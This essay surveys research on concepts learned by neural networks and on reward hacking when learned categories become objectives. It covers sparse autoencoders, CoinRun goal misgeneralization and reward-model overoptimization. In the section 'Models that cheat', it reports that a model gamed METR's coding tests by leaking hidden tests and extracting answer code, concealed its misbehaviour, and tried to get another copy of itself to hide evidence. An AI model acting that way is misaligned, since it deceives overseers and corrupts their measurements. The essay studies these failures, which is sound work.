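The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, because the probe found a weak signal of whether an answer would be right, and a model has no obvious need for that signal to answer. It does have to represent two numbers to add them. Removing a shared representation of the numbers, or of the animals in a science question, would better test whether shared concepts matter, and might change far more answers. Switching off single attention heads, the components that combine information from different words, changed up to 63% of answers in some models. But this intervention is crude, and the researchers take it to show only how important the heads are in general.

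### Comparisons with human categories

Networks may agree with one another about which items are close together and still not group things as people do. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 40 language models with the results of psychologists' experiments from the 1970s, including Rosch's work on typicality. The data cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture, birds and clothing.

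For each model, the researchers used a standard clustering method to sort the items, each represented by a list of numbers, into as many groups as people had used. They then measured how well the groups matched the human categories, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match. All the models did better than chance. The average score was about 0.45 for the representations a model starts from, before it processes any context, and about 0.55 for the best layer.

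Model size mattered less than one might expect. BERT-large (340 million parameters) scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger. Word2Vec and GloVe, two much older methods that represent words by which other words appear near them in texts, came close to the best scores of modern models. Much of the information about which things people class together therefore seems to be present already in which words they use near one another.

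The models did much worse on typicality. For most of them, the correlation with people's ratings was below 0.2, far weaker than the one Rosch and Mervis found between typicality ratings and counts of shared attributes. However, the models' correlations were measured on the representations that models start from, so they are only weak evidence about what a model computes when asked which birds are typical.

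Shani and colleagues also argue that the models compress their categories more efficiently than people do. They add up two costs, the first of which is the information that a grouping keeps about individual items:

I(X; C) = log₂ N − (1/N) × Σ n_c log₂ n_c,

where N is the number of items and n_c the number in category c. Eight items in two groups of four give 3 − 2 = 1 bit, while eight groups of one give 3 bits. The second cost is the average squared distance between an item and the centre of its group. Human categories have higher total costs than the clusters found by the machine, and the researchers suggest that people keep extra detail because it makes their concepts more flexible. But the distances in this formula come from the model's own space, and the clustering method looks for groups with small distances in that space. Human categories would probably have lost even if people compressed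 things very efficiently in a space of their own.

Psychologists also compare categories by asking which of three things is the odd one out. Someone who picks the paperclip from a robin, a sparrow and a paperclip has treated the robin and the sparrow as the most similar pair. From many such choices, researchers can estimate a similarity s for every pair of objects, using the rule

P(robin and sparrow belong together) = e^(s_RS) / (e^(s_RS) + e^(s_RP) + e^(s_SP)).

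If the two birds have a similarity of 3 and each has a similarity of 1 to the paperclip, the paperclip is the odd one out about 79% of the time.

Du and colleagues (2025), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected 4.7 million of these choices about 1,854 objects from models. They could predict the choices from 66 dimensions, many of which people could interpret, and the objects formed clusters similar to those in human judgments. Mahner and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, found that the dimensions behind similarity in networks trained to recognise images had more to do with how objects look, while those behind people's similarity judgments had more to do with what the objects are. Such a network would probably group an owl-shaped paperclip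 with the owls.

### Does a network have basic concepts?

All these comparisons treat a representation as a single point. To find a concept such as "paperclip" inside a network, researchers have to divide the representation into parts. A popular method assumes that a list of activations h is a sum of directions:

h = b + Σ xᵢWᵢ,

where b is a constant, each Wᵢ is a direction that stands for some feature, and xᵢ is how strongly the feature is present. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns such directions. It works as follows.

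1. An encoder turns the activations h into a long list of numbers xᵢ, often many more than there are activations.
2. A decoder multiplies each xᵢ by its direction Wᵢ and adds up the results, to get an approximation of h.
3. Training reduces the error in the approximation while keeping most of the xᵢ at zero for any one input, for example by adding a penalty in proportion to Σ|xᵢ|.
4. Researchers look at the inputs for which a particular xᵢ is large, and try to find a label for it, such as "birds" or "legal language".

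The third step includes a penalty because the activations alone don't determine the directions. As Yao and colleagues explain, one can mix the directions, undo the mixing in the numbers xᵢ, and get exactly the same h. Requiring most of these numbers to be zero rules out some of the alternative directions, but generally not all of them.

The sparsity penalty can also favour combinations over simple parts. Suppose that a layer represents "metal" by the direction (1, 0) and "bent" by (0, 1), and that a paperclip produces the activations (2, 2). An autoencoder that has learned only these two directions must use both to describe the paperclip, so its penalty is 2 + 2 = 4. One that has also learned the diagonal direction (0.71, 0.71) can use that alone, with a penalty of 2.83. If paperclips are common in the data, training will favour a separate feature for them, even though the network built its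 representation out of "metal" and "bent".

Experiments in 2025 found both problems in practice. Paulo and Belrose, in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting values. In one case, autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on part of the language model Llama 3 8B, had only 30% of their features in common across runs. The overlap depended on the type of autoencoder. Leask and colleagues, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, trained a second autoencoder on the directions found by the first. It split them further, dividing a feature for Einstein, for example, into features for scientists, Germany and fame. They also found that larger autoencoders contained information that smaller ones had missed.

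These results are evidence against treating a list of features as a list of the network's concepts. The network may still have definite concepts that the method fails to identify. But designers who wanted to attach a machine's goal to its feature for paperclips might find that feature in one run and not in the next, or find it divided into "metal", "bent" and "stationery", and be unable to tell from the activations which division to use.

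### Found in the world or copied from people?

Where networks do agree with one another or with people, they may have found structure that exists in the world, as Huh and colleagues propose, or they may have copied structure from data that people made. Language models learn from text in which people treat birds and furniture as separate categories, whether or not that division exists in nature. Even vision models trained without labels mostly learn from photographs that somebody chose to take, usually with one recognisable object in the middle.

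The copying reading fits the success of Word2Vec and GloVe, which learned only from human word use. It also fits the finding that training on pictures paired with text brings vision models closer to language models. Usama and Chang cite 2025 work by Li and colleagues that identifies overlap in data and tasks as a cause of similarity between networks. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) points out that the test items matter too, because a representation depends on the data as well as on the network. A person wrote each Wikipedia caption for its picture, and so had already decided what was worth mentioning.

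Some of the vision models in these experiments had learned from pictures alone, and the better language models still shared more neighbours with them than the weaker ones did, which favours the other reading. Photographers' habits may explain why there are so many pictures of robins, but they don't explain why robins look more like sparrows than like chairs.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks share structure but rejects the Platonic account of it. One objection is that Huh and colleagues' idealised argument for convergence assumes that every sense or medium records each event completely. Someone could then reconstruct the event from a picture or a caption alone, but no caption records that much. Another is that a statistical model of reality, as Huh and colleagues describe it, is not itself a representation, so representations can't converge on it. Landau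 and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, add that similarity between networks doesn't establish what their states represent, and is equally compatible with the weaker claim that large datasets lead to similar useful structures.

The two readings are also hard to separate because both can be true of the same category. If people's word for robins follows a real cluster, a network that copies people will learn that cluster too. An experiment to separate the readings would therefore need categories where people's classifications differ from the real clusters, and data that people did not select.

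1. Train one group of networks on recordings that nobody aimed or labelled, for example from cameras and microphones left at random places.
2. Train a second group on text and photographs made by people.
3. Train a third group on the same kind of human data, but replace some everyday categories with invented ones throughout, so that the texts treat steel clips and staples as one sort of thing and plastic clips as another.
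4. Compare the groups on new items, using the neighbour score with the shuffling correction, and with untrained networks as a second baseline.

If networks find categories in the world, the first two groups should agree about most things, and the third should still sort objects mainly by physical resemblance. If they copy categories instead, the first group should agree with the second hardly more than untrained networks do, and the third should follow the invented categories. The result will probably be mixed, with networks finding the categories of robins and gold in the world but copying the category of paperclips, at least for the plastic and owl-shaped ones.

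None of the studies described here ran such an experiment. The comparison with untrained networks covers part of the fourth step, and the work on overlapping data is relevant to the difference between the first two groups. But in each of the main comparisons, the language models had learned from human writing, and researchers tested them on items that people had chosen.

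## What goes wrong when a learned category is used as an objective?

A network that sorts a whole test set the way people do has shown that it can classify things somebody else picked. But if a machine's goal depends on the category, the machine picks the things itself, and it looks for whatever scores highest. This can go badly even when the classifier is as good as possible.

### Sorting and maximising

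Suppose that staples and paperclips come down a conveyor belt in equal numbers, and a sensor gives each object a number x for its springiness. The staples' readings follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and the clips' readings follow one with mean 2. Both have variance 1. The log-odds that an object is a paperclip are then

ln [P(clip | x) / P(staple | x)] = −(x − 2)²/2 + x²/2 = 2x − 2.

Anything with a reading above 1 is more likely than not to be a clip. A worker who sorts by this rule is right 84% of the time, and no other rule that uses only this sensor does better.

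| Reading x | Score (log-odds) | Chance that an object from the belt is a clip | How common the reading is among clips, compared with x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12% | 14% |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 61% |
| 2 | 2 | 88% | 100% |
| 4 | 6 | 99.8% | 14% |
| 10 | 18 | 99.999998% | About 1 in 80 million million |

Suppose a machine has to make the object with the highest score. It will make wire as springy as it can. At x = 10 the score is 18, nine times the score at the centre of the paperclip cluster, although fewer than one paperclip in a million billion has a reading that high. Wire that springy might be too stiff to slide paper into.

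The classifier correctly labels everything on the belt. The formula compares two groups, and if an object from the belt had a reading of 10, it would almost certainly be a clip. But the machine's wire came from neither group, and the formula doesn't allow for that.

The machine could instead maximise the density of clips, which is highest at x = 2. It would then make the most typical paperclip, and nothing would push it towards extremes. But an office manager who wants clips that grip better would only get average ones, and a researcher who wants a better drug doesn't want the most typical existing drug.

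The densest point also depends on the scale of measurement. If the logarithm of the clips' weight in grams follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.25, the densest point is 1 gram on the logarithmic scale but 0.78 grams on the ordinary one. With many features, the densest point may not resemble any real member. If clips vary independently in 100 features, each with variance 1, the densest point is a clip that is average in all of them. Real clips lie about 10 units away from it, and practically none lies within 5.

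### Goals learned from examples

An optimiser can change far more values in a photograph than in a reading from one sensor. In the 2010s, researchers found that changes to a picture too small for people to see could make an image classifier put it in another class with high confidence.

A picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose that each number runs from 0 to 1, and that a classifier's score for "dog" is a weighted sum of them, with every weight either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each number by 0.01 in a random direction typically moves the score by about 0.04, because most of the changes cancel out. Changing each number by 0.01 in whichever direction raises the score increases it by 0.01 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 15. Real classifiers are more complicated than a weighted sum, but the example shows how a classifier can handle accidental noise well and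 still fail against a deliberate search. When researchers let such a search continue, it produced pictures full of dog-like features that did not look like a dog.

The problem also occurs in newer systems that use learned judgements of images to train robots. *CriticHack* (2026) reports that evaluation can hide a visual reward model's errors on exactly the outcomes that optimisation makes more common.

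An agent can also learn to pursue something that merely accompanied its target in training. CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and earns a reward for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that trained only on levels with the coin at the right-hand end. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agents still dodged enemies competently but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The paper distinguishes this from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck and reaches neither the coin nor the end.

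In the training levels, "where the coin is" and "the right-hand end" had the same extension but different intensions, like "paperclip" and "thing in bin 14" in the warehouse, so the reward could not favour one over the other. *CoinRun* (2023) found that a standard agent, trained on 100,000 levels, picked up the moved coin 59.13% of the time, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. This small difference may only reflect the standard agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so it is weak evidence that the agent had learned anything about coins.

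More varied training helps a great deal. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with the coin anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level, and those agents went on to find coins wherever they were placed. The 2023 paper instead proposes an agent that keeps learning in the new levels without any reward, and reports that this agent turned back for coins the standard agent missed. But the researchers in all these experiments knew which two goals they wanted to separate, and they could move the coin. The owners of the guarded diamond can't vary the training in this way, because they have no labelled examples of a fake that nobody can detect.

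A contributor to an online discussion of the diamond maximiser expected an agent trained on examples of diamonds to make diamonds in settings like its training and do something unrecognisable elsewhere. On this view, the agent would be like people who use contraception even though evolution selected them for leaving descendants.

Critics reply that an individual's upbringing is a better comparison. Someone who grew up loving dogs would probably not use great power to create a future without them, and people in modern cities still make friends and tell stories, as their ancestors did. Upbringing does seem closer to how engineers train networks, since they choose the training data as well as the reward. But this is only limited reassurance, because one of these critics calculates that an agent that kept 95% of its goals each time it improved itself would have 0.6% of them left after 100 rounds.

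### Goals learned from rewards

Besides giving a language model examples of its goal, most developers train a reward model, a network that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The learned category here is something like "good answer", and it serves as the training objective.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a learned score is used as an objective. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they replaced people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the true one. This model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. They then optimised a language model against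 the smaller reward models.

The simplest way to optimise is best-of-n sampling. The language model writes n answers, and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. The researchers measured how far this moves the answers from the original ones by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which de Blanc used to compare an agent's old and new models. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. If d is its square root, the true score follows the curve

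R(d) = d × (α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. With reinforcement learning, the curve is d × (α − β ln d), which also rises and then falls. The table uses the made-up values α = 1 and β = 0.25.

| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence | d | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

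The reward model's own score rises with every row of such a table. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more data gave better true scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models learned almost nothing, whatever their size.

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In the mildest case, the measure is just noisy. If a reward model's score is true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise are normally distributed with the same variance, then an answer that scores 4 points above average has an expected true quality only 2 points above average. Picking high-scoring answers then yields less improvement than the scores suggest, but it is still worthwhile because expected quality keeps rising with the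 score. Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall, so this kind of noise can't be the whole explanation.

A common safeguard is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The best policy under such a penalty has an exact form, which *CriticHack* uses to predict which outcomes optimisation will amplify:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/λ),

where π₀(y) is the original probability of output y, r(y) its reward and λ the strength of the penalty. In the conveyor-belt example, suppose that the original machine copies ordinary paperclips and the reward is the score 2x − 2. The new machine's readings again follow a normal distribution with variance 1, but their mean is 2 + 2/λ. At λ = 10 the average clip has a reading of 2.2, at λ = 1 it has a reading of 4, and at λ = 0.25 it has a reading of 10. The penalty therefore sets a compromise between copying and maximising, but somebody still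 has to decide where to stop. In the experiments of 2022, it had about the same effect on the true score as ending the training early.

Later methods that skip the separate reward model and train directly on people's choices have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods, using GPT-4's verdicts as a stand-in for true quality. A correction that discouraged long answers did not help and may have made things worse. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), developers can slow the decline by repeatedly retraining the reward model on new feedback, though each round helps less. The survey also reports that reward models that reason before giving a score do better than simpler ones on validation tasks, but this advantage shrinks and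 often reverses once a language model trains against them.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, examined what the language models learn to do. They used small open models, with 1 to 2 billion parameters, from the Qwen and Llama families. Two much larger reward models defined true quality, and other language models agreed with their verdicts on about 86% of pairs. The main measure was

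capture index = 1 − (gain in true score) / (gain in the reward model's score).

If the reward model's score rises by 1 and the true score by 0.4, the index is 0.6. By the end of training, the index ranged from 0.41 to 0.66, so roughly half of the apparent improvement was not real. The true score levelled off instead of collapsing as it had in 2022. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the penalty for moving away from the original model.

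The researchers' two reward models were trained on preferences from the same collection and were equally accurate on new pairs (79.8%). But they had nearly opposite effects when used as objectives. The researchers measured these effects with factual questions and with questions about studies, laws and towns that don't exist.

| Language model | Trained against | Factual questions left unanswered | Invents details about things that don't exist |
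|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Neither | 10% | 83% |
| Llama | Neither | 21% | 95% |
| Qwen | Qwen reward model | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen reward model | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama reward model | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama reward model | 98% | 30% |

Neither reward model could distinguish true answers from false ones. The Qwen one gave higher scores to confident detail, and the Llama one to signs of diligence, such as an explanation of how to look something up. Each language model moved towards whatever its reward model overvalued. Agreement with a user's wrong suggestion hardly changed, because neither reward model scored it higher. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, so the percentages may not carry over, but the experiment shows that a learned category's accuracy on a test set doesn't determine what happens when a model is trained to optimize for it.

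### Goals given in words

Developers now also state a model's goals in ordinary language. OpenAI's Model Spec, which was revised several times in 2025, asks models to respect the spirit of an instruction as well as the letter. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models, which mostly explains the reasons for good conduct instead of listing rules. The constitution states that words such as "good" and "ethical" generally mean whatever they normally mean.

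Developers need a method for training a network to follow a document. In one method, a model reads a written principle and two answers, then chooses the answer that fits the principle better. Developers train a reward model on these choices. In another method, the language model learns to recall the relevant passages and reason about them before it answers.

Either way, the writers can leave "honest" and "harmful" undefined, because the model has already learned these concepts from an enormous amount of human text. This puts them in a better position than AIXI's designers, who could not tell which part of a program's memory represented diamonds. It is also a little like Putnam's account of "water", since the writers can refer to something they can't define. But a concept learned from ordinary usage may not settle unusual cases, such as a paperclip a micrometre long. And when one model's judgement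 of which answer is more honest is used to train another, that judgement becomes one more learned score for the second model to maximise.

People can also optimise a prompt by letting a program search for the instructions that score best. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) treats this as the same problem in another medium. As the search is allowed to move further from its starting point, the best achievable measured reward can only rise or stay the same, but the reward the designers intend may not rise with it. A misleading sentence in a shared prompt can affect every later answer to that type of task. But people can read a prompt, compare versions and restore an old one, which they can't easily do with a network's weights.

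### Does a model that understands us solve the problem?

Matthew Barnett claimed in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) that language models had made one part of the alignment problem much easier than researchers once expected. That part is value identification, the task of building a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones.

1. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Yudkowsky's employer, described this task as hard, largely because human values are complex.
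2. An adequate function would be about as reliable as an ordinary person's judgement.
3. GPT-4, then the leading language model, answers moral questions sensibly and usually does what its users mean, not what they literally ask for.
4. People can query it and read its answers, so they will soon have such a function in a usable form.
5. MIRI's researchers should therefore think that alignment is easier than they used to.

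Barnett argued that a mind may understand human values and still lie about them or stay silent, whereas GPT-4 outputs its judgment about them when someone asks. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI had expected advanced AI to misunderstand people.

Yudkowsky answered that he had always separated what an AI can predict from what it prefers. In his view, the complexity of human values matters because designers have to get all of it into the AI's preferences, and the AI's ability to predict those values doesn't put them there. He compared progress on prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be useful but don't address the reason such machines fail. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not expected language models to be so good so early. But he questioned what designers gain by asking an AI about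 values when they could already have asked a person.

Nate Soares raised a different difficulty. He argued that the hard part is singling out a concept that is still worth pursuing when a very powerful system optimises for it, rather than recognising that someone in labour with a flat tyre needs an ambulance. He doesn't think ordinary people can single out such a concept directly either. The conveyor belt illustrates his worry, because a judge who is reliable near x = 2 may have no useful opinion about x = 10, even if the judge is a person instead of a network.

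Others in the discussion defended Barnett. One wrote that a language model is unlike a stranger on the telephone because it can follow a system's whole train of thought at the system's own speed, and the two may even be the same network. Designers could then use the model's concepts directly instead of hoping to recover them from an alien mind. Another asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 predicts human preferences without sharing them, given that training visibly changes how it behaves.

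A more technical reply is that a better world model makes every concept easier to specify, including the wrong ones. Nobody has measured how many bits this takes, but suppose "what people value" takes 1,000 bits to specify in a weak model and "what people will approve of" takes 900. If a stronger model reduces these to 100 and 50, the wrong goal is still simpler. So the designers need to know whether the intended goal has become easier to specify than its rivals.

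A year later, Barnett regretted his wording but kept his main claim. He thought many people around 2015 had imagined an AI that follows its stated goal rigidly to a disastrous extreme, and that current models don't behave like that.

### Models that cheat

Both sides can test their views on models that understand a task and can also earn credit without doing it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It measures a model's 50% time horizon, the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day.

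METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy the task disallows. Some of GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic set-up, and the model's result depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

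| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considers none of these estimates a robust measurement of the model's ability. The first and last differ more than twentyfold entirely because they use different definitions of "completed the task", which would give nearly the same results for an honest worker.

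Misunderstanding seems an unlikely explanation for all of this. METR also noted that the model concealed misbehaviour, and OpenAI reported incidents that included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. It is hard to see why a model would hide something it represented as what the user wanted. METR had reported in June 2025 that OpenAI's o3 and other models used such tricks, although the models disavowed the tricks when asked and could recognise that these went against the user's intentions.

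This supports Yudkowsky's distinction. A model can have a good concept of what the user intends, and even report it, while something else determines what it does. This also weakens the practical side of Barnett's case, because a function that identifies good outcomes is of little use to a system that doesn't act on it. His claim about current models still holds if limited to "they usually do what we mean". The cheating appears in tasks where a program awards the score, and people who ask for a recipe or a summary seldom see anything like it.

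The evidence also doesn't show that the concept has no influence on behaviour. METR believes that the wording of the task and the prompt can affect how often models cheat, which would be surprising if models were indifferent to instructions. One participant in the 2023 debate suggested a middle position, that current models care about our preferences but not robustly enough to withstand strong optimisation. That fits the results of 2025 and 2026 better than either side's view.

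METR didn't establish what caused the cheating. One plausible cause resembles what happened in CoinRun. If automatic tests decide the reward in training, solving the problem and passing the tests usually go together, but when they don't, the reward can favour passing the tests. METR found it reassuring that the misbehaviour was so easy to see. It would worry more if future models cheated much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

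### Robust classifiers

Someone who replied to the diamond problem argued that a better classifier would remove much of the difficulty. He compared a machine that exploits its concept of diamond to a program that searches for adversarial images. Researchers have made progress on that problem. When they use a robust classifier to alter a picture of a cat until the classifier labels it a dog, the result actually looks like a dog. He thought the most promising approach was to track the classifier's uncertainty, so that the machine would aim for clear cases rather than borderline ones.

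The conveyor belt shows how this could work. Suppose 1% of the objects are neither staples nor clips, and their readings are spread widely, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10. The chance that an object with a reading of 10 is a clip now drops from near certainty to about one in 100 billion. The chance is highest, at 98.8%, for a reading of about 3.6. A machine that maximised this chance would make clips springier than about 95% of ordinary ones, but well within the range of real clips.

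So one extra group in the model is enough to stop the runaway search in this example. The drawback may be acceptable. The same writer expected that a diamond machine of this kind might recognise only stereotypical, cut-looking diamonds and so never build planets of pure carbon, but that it would still make a great deal of diamond.

The method works only if the classifier is uncertain about the right cases. The third group helped because it covered the strange wire. Training a classifier on human labels wouldn't make it uncertain about a fake that every person would call a diamond, so it would confidently steer the machine towards that fake. A robust classifier also wouldn't have been enough for GPT-5.6 Sol, which apparently could recognise cheating.

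Occasional checks by a better judge can make up for some of a classifier's faults. Wang and colleagues replaced the reward model's score with the true score in a random sample of cases, and penalized the language model when the reward model's score had been too high. When they checked 20% of answers instead of 2% and reduced the penalty to match, the language model's win rate was about 4 percentage points higher. Rare checks with heavy penalties did hardly better than no checks. When they checked only answers that a fixed rule flagged as suspicious, they found a small surplus of answers just below the rule's threshold.
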